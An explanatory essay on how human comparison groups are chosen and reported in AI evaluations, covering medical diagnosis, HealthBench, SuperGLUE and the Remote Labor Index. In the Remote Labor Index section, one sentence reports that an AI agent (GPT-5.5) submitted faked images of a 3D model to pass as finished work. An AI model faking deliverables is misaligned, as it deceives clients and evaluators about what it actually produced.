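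Goh and colleagues marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. Doctors named their three leading diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for each part. A score of 74% therefore means 74% of the available points rather than 74% of cases solved, so it isn't comparable with the 20% or 36% in Microsoft's test.

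| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% |
| Doctors with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the doctors' scores. The estimated gain was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors with usual resources. The confidence interval for that difference is very wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the researchers ran the model only a few times.

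The model alone scored 92%, so doctors who copied its answers would have scored about the same, but they evidently didn't copy them. Some may have overruled the model when it was right, and others seem to have used it like a search engine, asking it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. They had no training in how to use it, whereas the researchers carefully wrote the prompt for the model's solo attempt. The gap between the doctors' 76% and the model's 92% may therefore partly reflect the researchers' greater practice with GPT-4.

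The result also complicates the idea of giving people their "usual resources", because knowing which resources doctors could use tells us little about how much they get out of them. Two groups with identical access could produce quite different human baselines if one had used the tools daily for a year. Doctors today are far more used to language models than those in the trial were, and the models are much better, so the 2-point gain is a poor guide to what the same experiment would find now. The finding that should still hold is that a score for "doctors with AI" isn't necessarily the best that doctors and AI can do together.

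### Patients from a real emergency department

Whoever writes a test case decides what to include, however difficult the case is. Brodeur and colleagues partly avoided this by using the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. Their preprint had "superhuman performance" in its title, but the version that *Science* published on 30 April 2026 is titled *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*.

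The comparison group for this experiment was two attending physicians in internal medicine. They and OpenAI's o1 received the text of 76 patients' records as it stood at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing who or what had made them.

| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
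|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| On admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case in which the model picked out a history of lupus from the medical record. Lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body, can inflame the heart, and that inflammation turned out to explain the patient's condition.

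The model's lead was widest when patients first arrived and the least information was available. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), an epocrates summary for doctors, therefore suggests using such models for second opinions early in a patient's care, as an aid and not a replacement until researchers have tested them on new patients. But the sample is small. If o1's answers and the first doctor's were independent, the 95% interval for o1's 12-point lead would run from about 4 points behind to 27 points ahead. The true interval is probably narrower because both judged the same patients, but a 12-point lead over one doctor is still weak evidence about doctors in general. On admission, the two doctors differed by nine points, three times the gap between the model and the better doctor.

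Internists are a reasonable comparison group for patients about to be admitted to a hospital, but emergency doctors would be a more natural one for patients who have just arrived. Even a good emergency doctor might do badly on this measure, because the first task is to find out whether something is about to kill the patient, and the exact diagnosis can wait. To measure skill at that first task, researchers would have to ask which dangers to rule out first and how urgently.

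Brodeur and colleagues also gave a preview version of o1 the written cases from Goh and colleagues' trial. Its median score was 97%, which they compared with the existing scores of the trial's doctors. Reusing a human baseline saves money, and the conditions behind this one are well documented. But the doctors' scores stay fixed while new models are tested, so the comparison becomes less informative about current doctors as their tools and habits change.

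Another way to handle variation among doctors is to recruit more than one kind. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* uses records from a hospital database to compare an AI agent, MIRA, with two groups of doctors. The first consists of four board-certified doctors at a German university hospital, with 7 to 11 years in practice. The second is a mixed group of a radiologist with 12 years' experience, a specialist in blood cancers with 15, and four residents, one of whom had only just passed the licensing exam. All ten worked under the same conditions as MIRA.

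Reporting the two groups separately shows whether a result holds for experienced hospital doctors or only for a mixed group. But years in practice are a crude measure of the relevant skill. A radiologist spends the day reading scans and may not have taken a patient's history since training, so the second group's average could be low for reasons that have little to do with inexperience. The records also limit the test, because the "correct" diagnosis is the one the hospital coded. If the original team made a mistake, a doctor or an AI that gave the right diagnosis would be marked wrong.

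### How the comparison groups differ

| Study | Doctors | What they could consult | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues (preprint) | 21 generalists | Nothing | Recent journal cases, step by step |
| *Science* version of the same test | Generalists | Nothing, or textbooks and online references | Journal cases, step by step |
| McDuff and colleagues | 20 clinicians | Nothing, then search with or without AMIE | Journal cases, shown whole |
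| Goh and colleagues | 50 generalists and emergency doctors, about half in training | Usual resources, with or without GPT-4 | Unpublished written cases |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2 internists | Patients' records | Emergency patients |
| MIRA study | 10 doctors, from new graduate to specialist | Same as the AI | Hospital records |

No study in the table tested specialists in the relevant field who could talk to one another, though they normally settle the hardest cases. On rare diseases, these studies therefore compare AI only with generalists. That may be the right comparison for a patient at the start of an illness, who will see a generalist, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether a teaching hospital needs specialists such as rheumatologists.

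The AI scored higher in every comparison above that reports scores, whether or not the doctors could use references, and on both journal and emergency cases. Its lead ranged from 3 points over one internist to about 66 points over generalists without references. These figures come from different measures and models, so they can't isolate the effect of any one design choice. The most direct evidence comes from Microsoft's benchmark, where letting doctors use references cut the lead by 14 points while the system's score stayed at 83%.

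### The dispute over the *JAMA* article

In September 2026, Emanuel and Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI already outperforms doctors on several tasks. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors and publishes the journal, objected that evidence from simulations can't support that conclusion.

On naming a disease from written information, the evidence favours Emanuel and Khosla. Several teams reached the same result with different models, doctors and cases. The fairest objection to the early studies was that the doctors had no books, but when Microsoft gave them books, the AI still led by 47 points. Goh and colleagues used unpublished cases, so memorised answers cannot explain their result, and Brodeur and colleagues used cases from real patients. All the models in these studies except Microsoft's latest are also old by now. The only comparison group that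 might plausibly show doctors still ahead at this task is a team of specialists.

Limited access to specialists strengthens Nori and colleagues' case. Many patients wait months for a specialist or never see one, and the researchers expect AI to help most where doctors are scarce. For someone in a remote clinic, the alternative to AI is one generalist with a few minutes, so a win over a lone generalist is the relevant result.

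The Association's objection applies to what happens before anyone writes the information down. In the hand sanitizer case, MAI-DxO got a truthful answer to a direct question because the Gatekeeper had the patient's file. A real patient in treatment for alcohol withdrawal might well have denied it, but a doctor at the bedside could notice the smell, an empty bottle, or a hesitation before the reply. Typed cases deprive doctors of these clues, just as Turing's typewritten answers removed the voice. Even the emergency records were notes by nurses and doctors who had examined the patients and decided what was worth recording, so o1 was building on their judgement.

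Simulations made from journal cases also contain no healthy people, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, so they cannot measure how often a system raises a false alarm. If ten of 1,000 patients have a rare and serious disease, a system that detects 80% of cases finds eight of them. If it also wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the other 990, it sends about 50 people for frightening and possibly harmful tests, and only about one alarm in seven is real. A doctor who finds only six of the ten but raises five false alarms might do more good overall, but accuracy scores on the journal cases would not reflect the difference in false alarms.

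That is a strong argument against letting a system diagnose patients alone on the basis of these scores, and against assuming that patients would live longer if it did. It is a weaker argument that the doctors are better. The Association can point to skills that the tests leave out, but nobody has shown that those skills make up for the 47 points, or even the 33 points on the emergency cases.

EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. The study will include patients who forget, exaggerate and leave things out, and many who have nothing seriously wrong. The choice of doctors will matter as much as it did in the simulation. If they can examine the patient, use their normal references and call a specialist, the study will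 be the first to compare MAI-DxO with something close to ordinary hospital care.

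## HealthBench: doctors' written answers as a baseline

The doctors in the diagnosis studies were doing a familiar job, though under unusual conditions. For HealthBench, a health-advice test that OpenAI released in May 2025, doctors wrote replies to chat messages, which few of them do at work. Those who wrote without AI scored below the models. In a later version of the test, OpenAI gave doctors unlimited time, web access and questions from their own specialties. These doctors matched one leading model and came within a few points of several others.

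### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, some with patients and some with health professionals. Each ends with a message the model must answer. OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, and some were AI-generated while others came from people trying to make models fail.

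Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation. According to TechRound, there are 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and each is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for misleading advice. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is the points it earns minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible points.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever. The table scores three replies on an invented list of criteria.

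| Criterion | Short reply | Long reply | Long reply with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Explains that the dose of medicine depends on weight (7) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Advises plenty of fluids (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks how long the fever has lasted (4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains when to see a doctor if the fever continues (4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children (−8) | 0 | 0 | −8 |
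| Total out of 30 | 15 | 30 | 22 |
| Score | 50% | 100% | 73% |

The short reply is safe, but it scores lower than a long reply that recommends a dangerous drug. The long reply would still get 67% with a 10-point penalty for recommending aspirin. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls this scoring compensatory, because points on some criteria make up for failures on others. The Chinese medical benchmark it presents uses thresholds instead.

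Using an AI grader seems less of a problem than one might expect. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' grades about as often as doctors agreed with each other. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer models. The best AI grader in that study agreed with the consensus of ten physicians almost as well as a typical member of the panel agreed with the others (a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709). But four of the five models checked for bias rated their own answers more favourably than graders from other model families did. OpenAI also compared GPT-4.1 itself with doctors, so that model's score may be a little too high.

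### Writing alone and improving a model's reply

OpenAI asked some doctors to write replies without AI. It gave others replies from models available in September 2024, which they could improve. A third group could improve replies from o3 and GPT-4.1, OpenAI's best models in April 2025.

Doctors who wrote without a model's draft scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors who edited the models' 2024 replies improved them, but those who edited the 2025 replies did not. Digital Health Insights wrote that physician-written responses beat AI in the first round, but this is true only of replies that doctors had built on a model's draft.

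The editing results are better evidence about medical knowledge than the solo scores. A doctor editing a draft only has to correct mistakes and add what is missing, not decide how long a chat reply should be or what it should cover. Doctors evidently found things to fix in the 2024 replies, but they could add little to the 2025 replies that would earn points under the criteria.

The 2025 result also has less flattering explanations. Doctors may have cut material they thought unnecessary and lost points for it, or trusted a fluent draft and stopped looking for errors. OpenAI could test the first explanation by letting some doctors add to and correct the drafts but not delete anything.

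OpenAI's claim was fairly careful. It wrote in its announcement, as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark". It also acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the task may suit a model better than a physician.

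### Why a doctor's reply scores low

In a consultation, a doctor can ask one question after another, but HealthBench allows only one reply. A doctor who replies only by asking how long the fever has lasted earns 4 of the 30 points in the example, even if that is how they would sensibly begin in the clinic. A chatbot's usual reply, which gives several possible causes, warning signs and some next steps, suits the format much better.

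The models' developers had also been working towards this format for some time, while the doctors in the comparison group had no similar preparation. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* credits part of ChatGPT's progress to the physician-led work behind its health evaluations, in which doctors review model replies and describe ideal ones.

The questions may also have been unfamiliar to the doctors. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues classified 18,707 consumer questions from six benchmarks, including HealthBench, in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026). Only 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, which is the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices.

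An answer's length matters because many criteria concern completeness. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that an accurate answer can still fall short on completeness if it omits key steps, risks or next actions. A longer answer has more room for them.

It also has an advantage when doctors disagree about what is important. Suppose two doctors each think a good reply should make ten points, and they agree on six. If one doctor writes the reply and the other writes the criteria, the reply scores 60% even if it makes all ten points its author thinks it should. A model that makes all 14 distinct points scores 100%, whichever doctor wrote the criteria.

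A complete reply isn't always useful. In *Asking the Right Questions* (Shirvani, 2025), models wrote lists of questions for doctors to answer when consulting a specialist electronically. The best model, o3, covered up to 92.2% of what was in the lists by Stanford's experts. But the models' lists were consistently too long, and when Shirvani limited their length, they left out some of the most important questions.

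OpenAI can reply that physicians chose the criteria, so completeness is the profession's own standard. That defence is reasonable when the advice is for someone at home at night, who may not think to ask a second question. An extra paragraph takes little time to read, and missing a warning sign could do that person serious harm. The defence is less convincing when the reader is a busy colleague who wants one fact.

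### More time, the right specialty and the web

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own requests. The cases cover consultations, documentation and medical research, so they are closer to what doctors do. The scoring adjusts for reply length.

OpenAI also improved the human baseline by giving each case to a doctor in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and could use the web but not AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the scores.

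| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The doctors tied with Gemini and beat Grok. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 4.4 points higher than the doctors, and it gained another 10.9 points in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, which includes a search of medical literature. The workspace therefore accounts for more of the 15-point headline lead than the model does. Doctors might also have scored higher with that search tool than with the open web.

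The choice of cases probably worked against the models, as in the Last Translation Benchmark. About a third of the cases came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A model that ties with doctors on these cases would probably beat them on ordinary requests.

The Decoder objects that OpenAI both built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. OpenAI answers that its models also rank at the top of outside evaluations and that anyone can use the data. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical AI, used the data in November and sorted the cases into five kinds of work, such as diagnosis and treatment planning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on every kind, Claude Opus 5.5 at least 58.4 and Gemini 4 Argon at least 53.8. All three models' overall scores must therefore be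 well above the doctors' 43.7, even without the clinicians' workspace.

The independent run leaves some doubt about OpenAI's role, because it followed the official procedure and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. Any bias GPT-5.4 has toward OpenAI's style would also affect these scores. But that bias wouldn't easily explain why Claude and Gemini also score so far above the doctors.

The same results suggest that the length adjustment matters. When *InclusionMed* did not adjust for length, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max met 74.7% of the criteria on complete information, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra. With the adjustment, Qwen scored more than 20 points below GPT-6 Astra in most specialties. Long replies may explain part of that gap, though Qwen also did worse on accuracy and safety.

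*InclusionMed* left the original HealthBench out of its overall ranking because the eight models it tested scored too similarly. The original is therefore now of little use for telling current models apart, regardless of how good its human baseline is.

### Doctors as the standard of comparison

The benchmark in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) has doctors make decisions instead of writing answers. It tests *triage*, the first decision about how much care a patient needs. The ten physicians had an average of 12 years' experience, and most worked in family or internal medicine, where such decisions are routine. For each case, they answered yes or no to three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should see a clinician in person, and whether the patient needs a test, a referral or another medical resource.

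The cases came from posts to a medical forum on Reddit, messages from cancer patients, and two sets of exam-style descriptions. GPT-4o rewrote them to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to change the tone of a patient's message. Three doctors read each version, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. This produced 7,356 annotations, each containing one doctor's answers about one version. The doctors' majority vote on the original version counted as the right answer for all the rewritten versions.

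On the original cases, the doctors matched the majority 90.5% of the time and GPT-4o 91.7%. Unaided doctors had scored below models of that generation on HealthBench. Doctors may have done relatively better here because the task was familiar and required no writing.

The doctors also had an advantage, because each doctor's own vote helped decide the right answer. Suppose 70% of all doctors would say yes to a question. Three doctors chosen at random will all agree 37% of the time and split two to one 63% of the time. On average, each matches the majority in 0.37 + 0.63 × ⅔ = 79% of cases. A fourth doctor, who has no vote, would match it only 61% of the time. A model that behaved like a fourth doctor would therefore score 18 points lower than the doctors on such questions. GPT-4o did slightly better than the doctors despite this disadvantage.

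### How much the doctors disagreed

Gourabathina and colleagues report that the doctors agreed with each other 92.7% of the time on the original cases. They agreed less on the Reddit posts (85.9%) than on one of the exam-style sets (96.0%). The question they agreed on least was whether a patient could manage at home. Some of the disagreement may reflect how doctors interpreted the question rather than how they judged the patient, since the instructions allowed them to recommend both managing at home and coming in.

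The published figures are not quite consistent. If 92.7% is the share of pairs of doctors who agreed, the three doctors split two to one on about 11% of the questions, and they should have matched the majority about 96% of the time. A match rate of only 90.5% would require splits on more than a quarter of the questions. The true share of split questions could matter a good deal, because a model can score badly on them just by giving the same answer as the doctor in the minority.

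### Changes of gender and tone

The table shows how much accuracy fell when the wording changed. The tone column covers only the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages, which GPT-4o made more colourful by adding words such as "really" and "very". It compares them with the original versions of the same kinds of case.

| | Accuracy on original cases | Fall when gender changed or removed (points) | Fall with a more colourful tone (points) |
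|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90.5% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 10.4 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 3.3 | 3.5 |

GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama were almost as accurate as the doctors on the original cases, but only Llama stayed as accurate as they did when the wording changed. In one case, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch, and neither the doctors nor any of the five models recommended a test. When the patient sounded less certain, all five models recommended a test or other resource, but the doctors still did not. Uncertain wording could also lead models to recommend less care. When a cancer patient who had trouble swallowing asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, four of the models stopped recommending a visit that the doctors still recommended.

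The doctors' figures in the table probably overstate how much the wording affected them. Different doctors read the rewritten versions, so, like the fourth doctor, they had no vote on the right answer. Doctors' accuracy would have fallen a little even if the wording had made no difference.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts as well as the tone, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions where the doctors' majority stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen 13.0, while the doctors gained 0.8. The models' losses are good evidence that wording alone affected them. The doctors' scores held steady partly because the selection removed the questions on which their majority had changed.

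All five models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, though "unnecessary" means only that at least two of three doctors would not have ordered it.

### What one average leaves out

The doctors' average of 43.7 on HealthBench Professional doesn't show how much individual doctors differed. In the heart-risk study described earlier, doctors differed a great deal. The average also combines specialties, and the ten best models in *InclusionMed* scored from 23.0 to 70.2 on psychiatry alone. A hospital choosing a model for its psychiatrists would need to know how psychiatrists score on psychiatry cases.

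The average also doesn't separate a doctor's mistakes from differences of opinion with whoever wrote the criteria. The triage benchmark can help separate them because it has three doctors' answers to every question. Suppose the doctors agree on 80 of 100 questions and split on 20. One model goes against the majority on 10 of the split questions, and another on 10 of the unanimous ones. Both score 90%, but the first still agrees with one of the doctors each time, while the second contradicts all three. If OpenAI had two or three specialists answer each HealthBench conversation, and others write separate lists of criteria, it could find out how much of the doctors' missing 56 points comes from disagreement among doctors.

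## How human baselines are built and reported

Readers can argue over the medical studies in detail because the researchers described their doctors and what the doctors could look up. Many published comparisons don't give enough detail for this. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of general-purpose AI models, using a checklist they derived from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often claim "super-human" performance.

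When researchers barely describe the people they compared a machine with, their finding that the machine did better may be right, but nobody else can check it. The problem extends to companies' own safety reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models with the *STREAM* reporting standard and found noticeable differences. It suggests that developers could improve a good deal just by copying one another's best practices. Researchers are no better at describing raters. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers in which people rated long machine-written texts, and found that the papers frequently left out details of the procedure.

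### How SuperGLUE got its human scores

SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tasks, shows how a fairly careful human baseline can end up supporting a claim it was not built for. About a year after the release of its predecessor, GLUE, the best system outscored people on it by 88.4 to 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks. In one, BoolQ, the system reads a paragraph and answers a yes-or-no question about it. In another, WiC, it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

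Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers. For the rest, they hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, paying them an average of $23.75 an hour. Each worker practised on up to 30 examples and checked every answer against the official one. Those who completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median could continue. Five of them answered each of 100 randomly chosen test questions, or all 146 for one small task, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

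The result comes from the better half of a pool of crowd workers, voting in groups of five. That sets a higher standard than one typical worker would, but none of the workers were experts. Wang and colleagues disclosed this and warned that the scores depended on how clear the instructions were and how engaged the workers were.

Wang and colleagues also chose the tasks partly by how well people scored on them. They tested people and BERT, a leading language model of the time, on each candidate task and dropped those where BERT did better or came close. On one paraphrase task, for example, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. This made sense for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but it also ensured that people would start with a large lead. At launch, people averaged 89.8, 18 points more than the best system that Wang and colleagues built.

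### The "superhuman" scores of 2023

Four years later, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on SuperGLUE's public ranking. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores came from. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | People who answered | Test questions they answered | Pay per hour | Human score | Best system |
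|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Five crowd workers per question, by vote | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE | Five crowd workers per question, by vote | 500 of 3,000 | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowd workers in all | All 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC | Four native speakers, by vote | All 166 | Not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC | Individuals, averaged | 300 of 1,400 | Not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |

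Declerck and colleagues say the most glaring problem is that people and systems mostly answered different sets of questions. This criticism seems too harsh, because a random sample favours neither side, though it does make the human score imprecise. The workers got 89 of 100 BoolQ questions right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 94%. The best system's score of 92.4% falls within that interval, so its lead on that task could be due to chance.

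The baselines also differed in how they combined people's answers. WiC averaged individual scores, whereas a majority vote among five people who were each right 80% of the time could have reached 94% if their errors were independent.

Machines outscored people by the most on MultiRC, where people's pay is unknown, and ReCoRD, where it was lowest. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low effort by people would explain this, but these tasks also differed from the others in many ways besides pay.

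Some of the official answers were also wrong. In a MultiRC question about what affects an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct but "The object's mass" is marked incorrect. A person who understands the passage will treat the two answers the same way and lose a mark. A system is more likely to match the official answers to such questions, because it can pick up the answer writers' habits from thousands of training examples. BoolQ supplied 9,427 training examples, while the workers practised on at most 30.

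Declerck and colleagues also cite Nangia and Bowman's GLUE experiment, which used only questions on which all five workers agreed. This restriction moved the comparison in people's favour by more than 3 points on average. Part of that gain is automatic, since people are more likely to be right when they all agree. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clear questions than on the full set, which is hard to explain unless the systems had learned quirks of the test.

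For WiC, the team showed 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen six pairs of sentences and asked whether a word had the same meaning in both. Only 78 of their 149 answers (52%) matched the official ones, about what guessing would achieve, while the original WiC participants scored 80%. The official answer for one pair is that "fall" has the same meaning in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but 17 people disagreed and 7 agreed. The experiment shows that some questions have no clear answer, but not how common they are, because six pairs are very few and the team may have picked doubtful ones.

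Declerck and colleagues conclude that these scores gave no real evidence of superhuman ability, and that nobody had shown people to be better either. That was a fair reading of the specialised systems of early 2023, because the baseline measured screened crowd workers and "superhuman" means better than the best people.

### What to decide and what to report

Declerck and colleagues follow their criticism with recommendations, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what a report should contain. Together they cover a study from design to publication.

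| Stage | What researchers should do or report | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a baseline | If there is no human baseline, explain why and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores | A score that nobody can interpret |
| Choosing questions | Balance easy and hard ones, and replace them occasionally | An average that depends on the mix, and systems tuned to a familiar test |
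| Recruiting people | Give their number, qualifications, background and method of recruitment | Uncertainty about whom the machine beat |
| Preparing them | Train and motivate them, and report their pay | Confusion and low effort |
| Running the test | Describe the instructions, the permitted resources and any differences from the AI's test | Unequal conditions |
| Scoring | Explain how individual answers became one score, and justify using a different measure from the AI's | A result that depends on the choice of statistic |
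| Publishing | Release each person's answers | An average that hides disagreement or a few careless people |

Of these steps, releasing individual answers would probably help most. Readers could then work out the average, the majority vote and the best person's score. But when a comparison group consists of two or three doctors at a named hospital, their colleagues may be able to tell who scored what, and some doctors will refuse to take part.

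A fully reported human baseline can still be poor. A study that pays participants $3.60 an hour and reports the rate has met the reporting requirement, but its participants may still have rushed. Reporting the rate lets readers give the result less weight.

### Finished freelance work as the baseline

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids the problem of effort, because most of its human work comes from paid jobs that people had already done. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, a website for hiring remote workers, and bought samples of their past projects. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site. After screening, and with some projects from other sources, the index contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost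 $200, though some took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps on its own, receives the original instructions and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's work passes if a majority judge it at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

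| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and the November figure from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rate rose more than sixteenfold while the freelancers' work stayed the same, so the AI systems must account for nearly all of the increase.

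The models improved, but the test setup also changed. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent played a demanding client who sent work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its competitors, partly because it cost more to run.

The index includes human work for comparison but has no human score. Each freelancer's project counts as a success by definition. The freelancers presumably offered work that had gone well, and Mazeika and colleagues removed projects they found unsuitable. A second freelancer given the same instructions would sometimes miss a requirement or produce something worse, but Mazeika and colleagues did not measure how often.

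Suppose the second freelancer is exactly as good as the first, and evaluators see no difference in a fifth of the projects. The second freelancer would win half of the rest, and so match or beat the first in 20% + 40% = 60% of projects. An agent at 41.3% would then be about 19 points below an ordinary freelancer, though it is about 59 points below 100%. The real figure could well be higher than 60%, since evaluators who ask what a reasonable client would accept may overlook small differences. Hiring second freelancers for even 50 of the projects would give a useful estimate and cost about $30,000 at the index's average price.

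The evaluators' reliability should also be rechecked now that agents succeed more often. In 2025 they agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. The original evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgement, which is enough to notice an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, but perhaps not to find a hidden fault. In one case described by 新智元, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model itself could tell.

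The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so freelancers get no credit for being good at finding out what a vague client wants.

### The best people, the available ones or everyone

SuperGLUE compared AI with screened crowd workers, and the Remote Labor Index compares it with successful freelancers. Researchers and commentators disagree about which people AI should be compared with, mostly because they want the comparison to inform different decisions.

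Suppose an AI answers 80% of a set of tax questions correctly. The best advisers score 92% when given a day to prepare and all their reference books, and the only adviser in a small town scores 70%. The AI outscores 65% of all working advisers. A large company that already employs excellent advisers should keep them, but someone in the small town might do better with the AI. A government planning for the profession's future would want to know what share of all working advisers the AI outscores.

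Researchers have long tested machines against the best human players in games. Declerck and colleagues point out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov and its quiz program Watson played *Jeopardy!* champions, whereas language researchers often settled for a vague "human baseline". Anyone who wants to call a machine superhuman needs the stricter comparison, with experts who have time, tools and a reason to try, and so does an organisation that is considering doing without its specialists. This comparison is expensive, as the paid preparation in *TasteVal* shows, and the result will be imprecise if only a few experts take part.

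A top expert can also be the wrong standard for people who will never meet one. In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, Nielsen argues that an AI service, once it works, can reach billions of people, including those in remote towns and poor countries, while human services can't expand in the same way. In One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick proposes a more specific test of whether the best AI available at a given time and place would solve a problem better than the best person actually able to help. An aspiring founder with an experienced business partner should listen to the partner, but many founders have no one to ask. Mollick writes that many people also have no one available to help them with education or health care.

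This is the right standard for someone who has to decide today, but the lack of a human alternative doesn't make every AI good enough. Bad medical advice can be worse than none, and Mollick thought that GPT-4-era models could not yet do health care, education or therapy well or safely. A researcher applying the standard should therefore measure outcomes for people who get no help, as well as for those who see whoever is available.

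Using this standard also means treating the shortage of people as fixed. But a health ministry that can either buy an AI system or train more nurses should compare the system with the nurses it could train, not with an unstaffed clinic. Because the available person differs from place to place, someone also has to measure the baseline again for each setting.

An employer can test models against the standards it sets for its own staff. The research group Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average when held to the standards expected of human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published the following month, reports tests of six models, including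 the two newer ones in the title. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. These results are very informative about Epoch's own staffing, but another employer with easier tasks or lower standards could get the opposite answer from the same models.

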